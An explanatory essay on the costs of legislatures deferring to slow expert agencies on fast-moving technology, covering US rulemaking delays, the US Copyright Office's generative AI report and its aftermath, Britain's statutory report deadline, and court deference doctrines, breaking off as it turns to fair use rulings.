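# The cost of legislatures deferring to slow expert agencies on fast technology

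## Why legislatures wait for expert agencies, and how to measure the delay

Modern legislatures write few technical rules themselves. They pass a statute that sets an aim, such as safe workplaces or clean air, and leave the details to an expert agency, a public body whose specialist staff supply the advice, standards, tests or rules that lawmakers rely on. This is called delegation. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) traces the idea in the United States to an 1825 opinion by Chief Justice John Marshall, and cites an estimate that agency officials now write more than ninety percent of American law. But delegation takes time, and a technology such as artificial intelligence keeps changing while the experts work.

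The most obvious reason to delegate is expertise. Few legislators can say how much benzene a worker may safely breathe, or what a safety test of an AI model should contain, but an agency can hire people who can. Delegation also saves time, since a parliament sits for a limited number of days and a statute that fixed every number would need a new vote whenever one went out of date. The least flattering reason is that delegation lets legislators avoid blame. A member who votes for safe workplaces gets credit for the aim, while the agency that sets the exposure limit gets complaints from the employers who must pay for it. The motive affects the delay, because legislators who lack knowledge have reason to hurry the experts, while those who want to avoid blame benefit from the referral itself and lose little if the answer comes late.

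If Congress writes that an agency "shall" issue a rule, people with a stake in it can sue when the agency doesn't. The word "may" lets the agency decide whether and when to start.

Lawmakers ask agencies for advice, voluntary standards, tests and binding rules. Advice, such as the US Copyright Office's reports to Congress, is not binding. Voluntary standards are technical documents that people must follow only if a law or contract requires it; the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement laboratory, publishes many. Tests show a government what a product can do, and several countries now have AI safety institutes that test advanced AI models, usually by agreement with the companies. Of the four, only binding rules directly change what a company must do.

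When Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, under a 1970 act, it told the agency to adopt existing voluntary standards as binding rules within two years and let it skip public comment. Congress did not explicitly require anyone to keep the adopted text up to date. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that hundreds of OSHA requirements were still based on about 200 of these standards, and that the vast majority had not changed since OSHA adopted them.

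### How an American agency makes a rule

Most binding federal rules go through notice-and-comment rulemaking, which dates from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. At minimum, the agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, takes written comments from anyone, and publishes a final rule that responds to them. Congress, presidents and judges have since added many more requirements.

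Work on a rule begins well before the agency proposes it. A statute, a petition, an accident or the agency's own research puts a problem on the agenda, managers approve a plan, and staff may publish an advance notice asking the public for information. The analysis that follows is heavy at OSHA, because the Supreme Court requires the agency's standards to be technologically and economically feasible, and other courts expect OSHA to show this industry by industry. OSHA's staff and contractors visit worksites, generally only with the employer's consent, to learn what employers could do and afford. If they want to survey industry practice, designing the survey and getting White House approval takes at least a year.

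A significant draft goes next to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews rules. Under the executive order in force when GAO studied the process, "significant" covered, among other things, any rule with a yearly economic effect of $100 million or more, and OIRA generally had 90 days to review a draft. The agency then publishes the proposal and collects comments. OSHA also holds hearings, at which witnesses may face cross-examination. The agency revises the text and sends it back to OIRA for a second review. Under the 90-day limit, the two reviews together could take about six months. Some officials said that agencies also do extra internal checks because they expect outside review. Of the 12 rules in GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) that OIRA reviewed, ten were changed as a result.

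Courts delay rules both before and after agencies issue them. Anyone harmed by a final rule may ask a court to strike it down (within 60 days for OSHA standards), and a loss can send the agency back to the beginning. After losing twice in court over its first benzene standards, OSHA issued no permanent one for seven years. The delay before a rule is issued may be larger. Since the 1970s, American judges have taken a "hard look" at agency reasoning, expecting detailed explanations, serious treatment of alternatives and good reasons for any change of course. Agencies that expect this scrutiny prepare their defence before they publish anything, whether or not anyone later sues.

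### Four intervals

Dividing the delay into four intervals helps show who was handling the matter at each point, which a single figure does not. The intervals run from problem to request, from request to expert product, from expert product to binding rule, and from rule to compliance.

In an invented case, criminals begin using cheap voice-cloning software in March 2020 to impersonate people's relatives on the telephone. In September 2021 the legislature passes a law that asks a telecommunications agency how to detect cloned voices and lets it write rules. The agency publishes a technical report in March 2023, proposes a rule in December 2023 and issues the final rule in June 2025, giving telephone companies a year to comply.

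| Interval | From | To | Length | Who holds the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem to request | March 2020 | September 2021 | 18 months | Legislature |
| Request to expert product | September 2021 | March 2023 | 18 months | Agency |
| Product to binding rule | March 2023 | June 2025 | 27 months | Agency, White House reviewers |
| Rule to compliance | June 2025 | June 2026 | 12 months | Companies |

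The public waits 75 months from product to binding rule. Agency delay, the time between a question reaching an agency and an answer that changes what companies must do, is 45 months. Counting only from the proposed rule to the final one gives 18 months. All three figures are correct, and people who disagree about how slow government is are often citing different ones. The delay also depends on whether the law asks for a rule or only for advice, which will matter for AI. If this law had asked only for advice, the March 2023 report would have gone back to the legislature, and the public would have kept waiting for a binding rule until lawmakers acted again, if they ever did.

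### How long rules take

For its 2009 study, GAO randomly selected 16 major or otherwise significant rules that four agencies had finished between January 2006 and May 2008. They took just over four years on average from the start of work to the final rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission, whose rules did not go to OIRA at the time, averaged just over one year, the Department of Transportation just over three, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) five and a half, and the Food and Drug Administration seven. A rule on prescription drug labelling took nearly fourteen years, while requirements for human space flight, a very new subject for regulators in 2006, took less than two.

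Most of this time passes out of public view. Roughly 60 percent of the combined time in GAO's timelines came before the agency published a proposal. The start dates are the agencies' best estimates, and GAO warned that neither the agencies nor the rules were representative. It also found that the agencies kept almost no record of the staff hours spent on each rule, so nobody could say which requirement took the most time.

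The workplace study covers all 58 significant OSHA standards issued from 1981 to 2010. They took an average of 93 months, 39 of which came after the proposal. The fastest took 15 months and the slowest, on scaffolding in construction, took 19 years. The average rose from 70 months for standards finished in the 1980s to 118 for those finished in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s. The nine standards for which Congress or a court had set a time frame averaged 55 months, although Congress had also excused OSHA from some of the procedure for at least three of them.

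Later counts disagree, mostly because they start at different points in the process and cover different mixes of agencies. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports a study by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, in which rules with large economic effects took about two and a half years from their first appearance on the government's regulatory agenda, and almost four at the EPA. In Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, the average rises to 4.4 years for rules with an advance notice, twice the figure for rules without one. Legal Planet points out that the notice may not cause the delay, since agencies may use it for rules they already expect to be hard. OSHA averaged 12.5 years. Its limit on silica dust took over 19 years and will save more than 500 lives a year by the agency's estimate, which gives some idea of the harm a year's delay can do.

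The libertarian Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median rulemaking time of only 13 months. A few very long cases affect a median less than an average, and Cato's sample also includes some rules that agencies issued instantly. Even so, the four OSHA rules in the sample took about a decade each. Cato attributes the delay to particular agencies, and its numbers support that. There is no good recent study that follows rules from first work to final text across the whole government. *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) still takes its four-year average for ordinary rulemaking from GAO's 2009 sample of 16 rules.

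### The ossification dispute

The argument behind these counts is more than thirty years old. At a conference at Duke University in 1990, Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA, described rulemaking as ossified, or hardened like tissue turning to bone. McGarity (1992) gave the claim its standard form in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, arguing that added procedures, required analyses and outside review had made rulemaking so rigid that agencies were looking for ways around it, often ones that gave the public less say. Even an agency acting in good faith will write few rules if it expects each one to take five to ten years and to have only an even chance of being upheld in court.

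The Yackees, a law professor and a political scientist at the University of Wisconsin, tested McGarity's claim on the Department of the Interior. They chose Interior because its main agencies existed both before and after rulemaking supposedly hardened in the mid-1970s. They matched 2,792 proposed rules from 1950 to 1990 to final rules. If McGarity was right, the later period should show fewer rules, more abandoned proposals and longer waits. Instead, the yearly number of rules rose by more than half, and the share of proposals that Interior finished barely changed, from 89 percent to 88 percent.

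Before 1976 the Interior Department completed about 90 percent of its rules within a year of proposing them. Afterwards it completed 65 percent within a year and took about two years to reach 90 percent. Yackee and Yackee accept that this is a real slowdown but deny that it amounts to ossification. They apply the standard of McGarity himself, who treated one to two years as normal for the Federal Trade Commission in the 1960s and five years as troubling. Very few Interior rules took five years.

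Earlier studies listed in a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, had similar findings. A 1992 study of 150 EPA rules found almost no link between White House review and how long the rules took. A 2000 study of 71 rules that courts had sent back concluded that the agencies still largely got what they wanted.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that nothing in the Yackees' data contradicts the thesis, and objected to their method, dataset and period. A companion piece of the same title from the GW Regulatory Studies Center proposes that people who know an agency's subject should judge what counts as "too long", and a great many of them say that slow rulemaking does serious damage. That test is weaker than it sounds, since specialists in a hazard will nearly always want the rule sooner. The Yackees themselves raise a better objection.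 They measure from the proposal, which leaves out the earlier stage where GAO found that most of the time goes, and they cannot count the rules an agency was afraid to propose.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than McGarity's. Ordinary rules move from proposal to final text in a year or two. Technically hard rules that a strong industry opposes can take a decade, much of it before the public sees a draft. Officials told GAO that complex or new subjects usually take longer, which suggests that a rule on advanced AI would also be slow, though the space-flight rule shows that rules on new subjects are not always slow.

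### The pacing problem and the speed of AI

The worry that technology changes faster than the law governing it is called the pacing problem. Larry Downes's *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) states as a rule that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change in small steps. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert used the phrase as the subtitle of a book they edited in 2011, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. David Collingridge had argued by 1980 that a new technology is easy to control before anyone knows what harm it will do, but expensive to control once the harm is plain.

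Some of the lag is therefore deliberate. Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, an article for actuaries, notes that regulators wait until they understand a product and expect it to last, a habit that worked when inventions took decades to spread. The rest comes from procedure, and writers who agree that rulemaking is slow disagree about the remedy. Cohen and colleagues describe well-funded companies using the comment stage to stall rules and prepare lawsuits, and want agencies to have quicker tools. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, concludes that legislatures should mostly leave new technology to the existing general law of fraud, contract and injury.

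Whether a delay is long depends on how fast the technology changes. For AI, a useful measure of that speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models released since 2019, and calculated how long a task, in human working time, each model could complete with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years, reaching roughly 50 minutes for the best model at the time. It said the pace might have increased in 2024, and later models have exceeded the trend, so seven months is a cautious figure.

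| Measure of delay | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median rule, Cato Institute | 13 | 1.9 | about 4 times |
| Rule of large economic effect, Public Citizen | 30 | 4.3 | about 20 times |
| Sixteen rules, GAO | 48 | 6.9 | about 115 times |
| Workplace standards, GAO | 93 | 13.3 | about 10,000 times |

The bottom row extrapolates a six-year trend nearly eight years ahead, so it deserves little trust. Task length also measures ability, and a model that can work for longer is not necessarily proportionally more dangerous. Even so, the four-year row is concerning. If an agency began writing a rule in March 2025 for models that could do 50-minute tasks, and took four years, it would finish in 2029. If the same trend held, models by then could carry out about two and a half weeks of skilled work.

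## Congress and the Copyright Office's report on generative AI, 2023–2026

Generative AI, software that produces text, images, music or video on request, raised questions for copyright law almost as soon as the public could use it. Companies had trained their models on copies of books, pictures and recordings, usually without asking the owners, and users wanted to know whether they owned what the models made. Congress already had an expert agency for such questions, the US Copyright Office, which is a department of the Library of Congress. The Office registers copyrights, and the law requires it to advise Congress and conduct studies. It has about 450 full-time employees, fewer than in 1976, according to the *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter* (2026), the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Office.

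The Office can issue regulations to administer the Copyright Act, but it cannot decide whether training an AI model violates the Act. Courts decide that unless Congress changes the law. The Office could therefore only give advice on most of the AI questions.

### A study with no legal deadline

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Senators Chris Coons and Thom Tillis asked the Copyright Office about its plans for AI. Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, answered in December that the Office would consult widely and open a public inquiry in 2023. No statute ordered the study or set a date for it.

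On 16 March 2023, the Office announced its AI initiative and published guidance on registering works that contain AI-generated material. Applicants had to disclose AI content that was more than trivial, and the Office would register only what a human had contributed. The Office could issue this guidance immediately because it is responsible for registration. The courts agreed with its rule that an author must be human, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026).

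The wider study went more slowly. In April and May 2023 the Office held four public listening sessions, one each on writing and software, visual art, film and games, and music. More than 4,000 people joined live. It also ran two webinars and met artists, academics and technology companies. On 30 August it published a notice of inquiry, a formal call for comments, with 34 questions on four subjects: training on copyrighted works, copyright in what the models produce, liability when that output infringes, and output that imitates a real artist's identity or style. It extended the comment period twice. By December it had more than 10,000 comments, from every state and 66 other countries. Reading them individually took staff several months.

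On 23 February 2024, the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) wrote to the leaders of the House and Senate subcommittees on intellectual property that it would publish the report in parts and aimed to finish by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year.

| Part | Subject | Target in February 2024 | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Digital replicas (realistic fakes of a person's voice or appearance) | Spring 2024 | 31 July 2024 |
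| 2 | Copyright in AI outputs | Summer 2024 | 29 January 2025 |
| 3 | Training on copyrighted works | By 30 September 2024 | 9 May 2025, as a "pre-publication" version |

The report's target dates slipped repeatedly. In June 2024 Perlmutter told a House committee to expect Part 2 by the end of the summer and the rest in the autumn. In early October the Library of Congress gave the end of the year as the target. On 16 December the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) moved Part 2 to after the New Year and Part 3 to the first quarter of 2025, then missed the Part 3 target by more than five weeks. Part 3 appeared about 30 months after the senators' letter and 17 months after comments closed. On the METR trend, the length of task that AI models could complete doubled about four times between the letter and Part 3.

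On 25 October 2024 the Committee on House Administration (2024), which oversees the Library of Congress, sent Perlmutter a letter signed by its Republican chairman, Bryan Steil, and its senior Democrat, Joseph Morelle. They said the absence of the report's missing parts created uncertainty for whole industries and "hinders lawmakers' ability to craft effective policy". They said they had received no formal update and asked for one within a week.

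Perlmutter replied in five days. The Library had already answered the committee's staff in writing on 4 October, the day they asked. Perlmutter said that the timetable was "purely internal" and that the Office had set the dates itself. They had slipped by a few months, she said, partly because of competing statutory and court deadlines. She added that because the issues were so complex, the Office would put the quality of its analysis ahead of its target dates.

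The Office's workload supports her point about competing deadlines. Every three years it must review which uses of copyrighted works to exempt from the ban on breaking digital locks. The round that began in June 2023 involved 37 petitions to renew exemptions, 11 petitions for new or wider ones, several rounds of comments and three days of hearings. It produced a 200-page recommendation, and the final rule came out on 28 October 2024, three days after the committee's letter. In the same period the Office was finishing a joint study of non-fungible tokens that senators had requested. It was also registering more than 424,000 copyright claims a year, Perlmutter told the Senate (*Testimony of Shira Perlmutter*, 2024).

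At the Copyright Office, work with a legal deadline delayed work without one. GAO found the same pattern at OSHA, which finished standards sooner when Congress or a court had set a time frame. The law also set a start date of January 2024 for the Office's review of the bodies that run a licensing scheme for online music. The Office began on time but was still preparing its recommendation in May 2026. The argument that the delay improved quality is harder to test. The Office did choose to publish the parts of its AI report one after another, and it left training, the subject of most of the lawsuits, until last.

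The executive branch also tied its work to the report. In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden directed the head of the Patent and Trademark Office to recommend possible executive action on copyright. The deadline was 270 days after the order or 180 days after the Copyright Office published its study, whichever came later, so delays to the study could push back the recommendations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, when only Part 1 of the study was out, so the 180 days had arguably never begun.

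### What the Office told Congress to do

Only Part 1 of the three-part report called for a new law. It described how easily anyone could now make a convincing fake of another person's voice or face, and identified gaps in existing law. The Office said federal legislation was urgently needed and recommended a lifetime right for everyone, famous or not, against the knowing distribution of unauthorised replicas. It also proposed exceptions for free speech, protection from liability for online services that meet certain conditions, and limits on people's ability to sign the right away.

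In Part 2, the Office advised Congress not to change the law. Copyright does not cover purely AI-generated material, but a person who uses AI as a tool, or who arranges AI material within a larger human work, can still copyright what they contributed. The Office concluded that typing prompts does not give a user enough control to count as an author, "given current generally available technology". That conclusion is tied to the tools of early 2025 and may need another look as products give users finer control. The Office has been slow to follow up here too. In October 2024 it planned to update its registration guidance in early 2025, and in May 2026 Perlmutter was promising further guidance later that year. Meanwhile, the number of registered claims that include AI material had grown from well over 100 in early 2024 to more than 7,000.

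Part 3 concerns fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. The Office found that building a training set and training a model both involve copying that would infringe unless a defence applied, and that fair use would cover some of this copying but not all. This would depend on which works a company used, where it got them, what the model was for and what guardrails limited its output.

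The most disputed passage is about the fourth fair use factor. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026), the Office suggested that AI output could harm authors by flooding the market with competing works, even when no single output resembles a particular book. The Copyright Act does not mention this kind of harm, known as market dilution, and no controlling court decision has clearly recognized it. If courts or Congress recognized it, AI companies would have a much weaker defence.

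The Copyright Office advised Congress to wait. Companies and rights holders had begun to sign licences in music, news and images, and the Office wanted that market to develop without government intervention. It had reservations about compulsory licences, under which the law lets anyone use a work for a set fee, and about schemes that require owners to opt out. It suggested that if licensing failed in a particular field, Congress could consider extended collective licensing, in which an organisation grants licences for a whole class of works, including works whose owners never joined it.

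Perlmutter defended this advice at a Senate hearing on 12 May 2026. According to Donaldson's *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?* (2026), Tillis, by then the subcommittee's chairman, worried that a "wait-and-see" approach would repeat what had happened in patent law, where the test for what can be patented had become narrower than Congress intended. Perlmutter answered that fair use was flexible enough for now and that good statutory text would be hard to write. She thought any rule written at this stage would probably be too broad or too narrow (IPWatchdog, *Senators Defend Copyright Office Independence*, 2026).

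The White House also wants Congress to hold off, but for nearly the opposite reason. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that in its March 2026 framework for AI legislation, the administration said it believed training does not violate copyright law and asked Congress not to interfere while the courts decide. The Copyright Office expects the courts to find some training unlawful and the administration hopes they will find none, so both can recommend waiting without having to persuade Congress.

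Waiting favors AI companies, which can keep training while the cases run. Copyright owners who object have to sue, and they had filed more than 150 lawsuits by November 2026. Several bills would reduce the companies' advantage, but none had become law. The TRAIN Act would let owners subpoena training records, the CLEAR Act would make companies disclose which works they used, and others would make companies liable for training on some or all copyrighted works. Perlmutter's case against legislating on fair use does not really apply to the TRAIN and CLEAR Acts, since disclosure would leave the fair use question to the courts and give them better evidence.

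### The Register's dismissal and the unfinished Part 3

The Office released Part 3 during a political fight over the Library of Congress. President Trump fired the Librarian, Carla Hayden, on 8 May 2025. The Office put out the pre-publication version the next day, and a day later the administration moved to fire Perlmutter, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Generative AI Training May Not Qualify for the Fair Use Defense* (2025). The timing led many people to connect the report with her dismissal, but it doesn't prove a connection, since the administration had started removing the Library's leadership before Part 3 appeared. The Office said it released the report early because members of Congress and others had been asking for it.

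The administration named Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, acting Librarian. Perlmutter sued, arguing that Blanche had no valid appointment and could not remove an official of the legislative branch. In September 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington let her return to work while her case continued. The administration asked the Supreme Court to suspend that ruling, and the justices held the request until they had decided two other cases about the president's power to fire officials.

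The Supreme Court decided those cases on 29 June 2026. In one, the justices held that a president may remove members of agency boards despite laws that require a good reason. In the other, they held that members of the Federal Reserve's board must get at least some process before being removed. The next day they refused the request about Perlmutter in an unsigned, two-sentence order, noting that they were not ruling on the merits, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026). She therefore keeps her post for now, and the courts have not settled whether a president can fire the Register. The administration has since asked the appeals court to let it remove her, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.

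The U.S. Copyright Office appears not to have published a final version of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). In a note on the opening pages of the pre-publication version, the Office wrote that it would publish a final version "in the near future" and expected no substantive changes. By August 2026, its *Artificial Intelligence Study* web page gave the timing only as "in the future". The Congressional Research Service was still citing the pre-publication version on 17 November 2026, eighteen months after its release.

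The dismissal can explain only part of this gap. Perlmutter was out of office for about four months, and by December 2026 she had been back for almost fifteen. The Office said it had finished its analysis, so little work should have remained. Politics is a likelier obstacle, though the evidence is circumstantial. A final Part 3 would put Perlmutter in open disagreement with an administration that is trying to remove her. The administration's Justice Department also filed a brief in September 2026 supporting OpenAI's defence in a copyright suit. A final report would not be binding, but Lowenstein Sandler expects it would carry more weight with judges and legislators than a draft.

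The earlier delays made this possible. If the Office had met its first target, it would have published Part 3 in September 2024, before the presidential election and more than seven months before the firings. A late report can come out after a change of government, and advice without legal force depends more than a rule does on the standing of the people who give it.

Congress may change that standing. On 8 June 2026 the House passed H.R. 6028, the Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act, by voice vote. The bill would give congressional leaders the president's power to appoint the Librarian of Congress and let the president appoint the Register, whom the Librarian has traditionally chosen. Mullin (2026) opposes the bill in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. According to the post,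 as reprinted on Techdirt, the Senate would confirm the Register and the Library would no longer supervise the Office.

Supporters say that much of the Office's work, such as administering the copyright system, is executive and belongs under an official the president chooses. The bill's sponsor, Morgan Griffith, says it will improve continuity and congressional oversight. Morelle, who had signed the 2024 letter about the late reports, accepted the bill after it gained a transition period, according to Roll Call's *House votes to take over librarian of Congress appointment power* (2026). Library groups and technology groups argue that it would politicise advice on AI. Part 3 gives some support to their worry, because a Register who owed the job to the president would have had a strong reason not to publish it. Mullin, however, says the present Office has long taken sides in copyright disputes.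 The bill needs enough votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. The podcast notes for Future Knowledge's *The Future of the Library of Congress* still described the restructuring as a proposal in mid-November 2026.

### The digital replica bill

Digital replicas are the clearest test of who was slow, because the Office asked Congress to act on them and called the need urgent. In a 2019 report on authors' rights, the Office had already suggested that Congress could consider a federal right of publicity, which would give people control over commercial use of their identity. House members introduced a bill against AI fakes in January 2024, six months before the Office published Part 1 of its AI report, so they did not need the report to start drafting. The Office says it covered replicas first partly because Congress was already working on them.

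Senators introduced the NO FAKES Act on 31 July 2024, the day the Copyright Office published Part 1 of its report, and a House version followed on 12 September. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Members introduced new versions in 2025 and a revised Senate bill in 2026, which the Senate Judiciary Committee approved unanimously on 18 June 2026. The revised bill would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026) and require online platforms to remove unauthorised AI replicas (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026).

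In July the NO FAKES Act was on its way to the full Senate (Siler, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*). It had not become law by mid-November, when the Congressional Research Service could cite only state publicity laws and federal trademark law as possible protection against a simulated voice. If both chambers do not pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Congress did pass a narrower law in April 2025, the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes.

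Congress has delayed longer than the Copyright Office on the misuse of people's likenesses. The Office published Part 1 about 16 months after starting its initiative, and Congress has now had it for 28 months. Perlmutter told senators in May 2026 that people were being harmed by the misuse of their likeness "every day", and no committee was then waiting for further advice on the issue.

Other reports by the Office have had similar histories.

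| Subject | Office's report | Act of Congress | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| General revision of copyright law | 1961 | 1976 | 15 |
| A tribunal for small copyright claims | 2013 | 2020 | 7 |
| Music licensing | 2015 | 2018 | 3 |
| Digital replicas | 2024 | None by mid-November 2026 | More than 2 |

These are favourable cases, since the first three reports did lead to laws. The Office has argued for decades that radio stations should pay performers for playing their recordings, but Congress has never required it. By these standards 28 months is not unusual, but it is a long time if the technology keeps improving at anything like its recent pace.

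### The revision of 1955–1976

The copyright law that courts now apply to AI took 21 years to produce, about 15 of them spent in Congress after the Copyright Office had made its recommendations. In 1955 Congress funded a programme of studies by the Office towards replacing the Copyright Act of 1909, which predated radio, television and computers. The Office produced or commissioned dozens of studies, and the Register sent Congress his recommendations in 1961. The first revision bills followed in 1964. The House passed one in 1967, but it stalled in the Senate, largely over whether cable television companies should pay for the programmes they carried. President Ford signed the new act in October 1976, and most of it took effect in 1978.

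Congress passed narrower laws while members argued over the main bill. From 1962 it repeatedly extended old copyrights that would otherwise have expired, and in 1971, as cheap tape copying spread, it protected sound recordings. Where Congress did not act, the courts applied the old statute. The Supreme Court ruled in 1968 and again in 1974 that cable companies did not infringe copyright when they retransmitted broadcasts, so the companies had little reason to hurry a bill that would make them pay.

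Perlmutter presents the 1976 Act as a success of deliberation, because Congress tried to "future-proof" it. The fair use provision is good evidence for that. Congress wrote it as four open-ended factors, which judges can apply to AI training fifty years later without an amendment. But twenty-one years of work on the Act did not settle how copyright should apply to computers, the fastest-moving part of the subject. Congress had referred that question to another group of experts, a separate commission it created in 1974, and the Act kept the existing law on computer uses in place for the time being. The commission reported in 1978, and Congress adopted its main recommendations on software in 1980.

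The 1971 law on sound recordings is probably the more useful precedent for AI. Congress took one urgent problem, with a clear harm and a fairly simple remedy, out of a bill that was stalled over another issue. Digital replicas fit that kind of problem much better than AI training does.

### Britain's statutory deadline

The British Parliament set a legal deadline for its wait. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the government consulted on whether AI developers should be free to train on copyright works unless the owners opted out, and more than 11,500 people and organisations responded. The House of Lords voted several times to amend a data bill then before Parliament to require AI companies to disclose which works they had used. The House of Commons rejected the requirement each time, and the Lords gave way in June 2025.

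The resulting Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put duties on the government instead of the companies. Ministers had six months to make a progress statement and nine months, until 18 March 2026, to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in developing AI. Currier (2026) reposted an article of 23 April 2026 in which lawyers at K&L Gates described the government's report as recently published, which is consistent with the deadline but doesn't establish the exact date. According to the lawyers, the government confirmed that balancing the interests of rights holders and developers was complex, and it indicated likely scenarios.

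The deadline saved little time, if any. The British report came 13 or 14 months after public comments closed, compared with 17 months for Part 3 of the American report and about eight for Part 1. The deadline's advantage was that Parliament knew when to expect the report and ministers were legally required to deliver it, whereas the Copyright Office could change its own dates by letter. But the act set no deadline for the government to decide what the law should be. After the report came out, British authors, like American ones, had official advice about AI training but no new rule.

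## Courts that waited for an agency and courts that ruled without one

The Copyright Office and the White House both advised Congress to leave AI training to the courts. But judges defer to experts too, and American law gives them two ways to do it. A judge can pause a lawsuit until an agency answers a question the case depends on, or decide the case now and give some weight to the agency's existing view.

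### Pausing a case and weighing a view

The doctrine behind the pause is called primary jurisdiction. It dates to 1907, when the Supreme Court held that a company suing a railway over its freight rates had to take its complaint to the Interstate Commerce Commission first. The doctrine applies when a court has the power to hear a case, but one issue in it concerns a subject that Congress put in an agency's charge, and the answer takes technical knowledge or should be the same across the country. There is no fixed test. The federal appeals court for the western states tells judges to also consider efficiency, and not to wait for an agency that has shown no interest in the question.

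A judge generally cannot order the agency to reply. The judge pauses the case and gives one of the parties time to ask the agency, so an agency that doesn't answer can delay the lawsuit until the judge stops waiting.

The other kind of deference is Skidmore weight, named after a 1944 case about whether firefighters at a Texas meat-packing plant should get overtime for hours spent on call. The Supreme Court held that the weight given to the views of the official who enforced the law should depend on how thorough and well reasoned they were, and whether they were consistent with the agency's other statements. A judge who finds the agency's view unconvincing can reject it.

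Between 1984 and 2024 a stronger rule covered many agency readings of statutes. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, if a law was ambiguous and Congress had put an agency in charge of it, judges had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even one they thought second best. The Supreme Court ended that rule in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now find the best reading themselves. They can still give an agency's reading *Skidmore* weight, and Congress can still expressly leave a decision to an agency. A legislature that wants the agency's answer to bind the courts has to write that into the statute, because ambiguity alone no longer requires judges to defer.

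### Three years without an answer on autodiallers

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bars calls to mobile phones from an "automatic telephone dialing system" without the recipient's consent. Recipients can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law. Congress defined the system as equipment that can store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and then dial them. By the 2010s most companies called from lists of customers or debtors instead of dialling at random. The ban covered almost any device that stored and dialled numbers if the words about a generator applied only to "produce", but it excluded most modern dialling software if they also applied to "store".

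The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, had long read the definition broadly. In March 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington threw out the FCC's latest interpretation, partly because it seemed to cover every smartphone. The FCC asked for public comments in May, and again in October after the appeals court in San Francisco adopted a broad reading of its own. Defendants asked trial judges to pause their cases until the FCC decided, and some agreed. They had good reason, since most courts then thought that a final FCC order on the 1991 act bound trial judges, and a judge who ruled early might have had to start again.

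The FCC never answered the general question. In June 2020 its staff issued a narrow ruling on one kind of texting platform. By the end of July 2020, three appeals courts favoured the broad reading and three the narrow one, so a company could lawfully use a dialler in Chicago and face a class action for using the same one in New York. The Supreme Court settled the matter in *Facebook v. Duguid* on 1 April 2021, almost 35 months after the FCC's first request for comments. Noah Duguid, who had never had a Facebook account, had received text messages about logins to one. The justices ruled unanimously for Facebook, holding that equipment falls under the ban only if it uses a random or sequential number generator to store or produce the numbers.

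Suppose a debt collector had made 100,000 calls from a stored list. In May 2018, on the broad reading, the people it called would have had claims worth at least $50 million. If the court had paused the case, they would have gone without a hearing for nearly three years while phone records and memories got worse, and the pause alone would not have stopped the calls. The collector would have spent those years under the threat of a large judgment but saved most of the expense of litigation. After *Duguid*, the claims would have been worth nothing. The collector would have benefited from waiting, while a competitor that settled in 2019 would have paid for calls that the ban did not cover.

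So the pauses prevented some wrong judgments. The FCC's expertise played no part, since the dispute was about grammar and the FCC did not resolve it. Judges now have less reason to wait for an agency's reading of a statute. The Supreme Court held in June 2025, in a junk fax case under the same act, that trial judges do not have to follow the FCC's interpretation. A judge who pauses a case for an agency's legal opinion may wait years and still have to decide the question, so pausing makes more sense when the question is technical.

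### Two fair use rulings in one week

Judges had no comparable reason to pause the lawsuits over AI training, because Congress left fair use to the courts. The Copyright Act requires judges to consult the Register only on whether an error in an application would have led the Office to refuse registration. Most of the fair use argument concerns the first of the four factors, the purpose of the copying, and the fourth, its effect on the market. Judges call copying "transformative" if it serves a new purpose.

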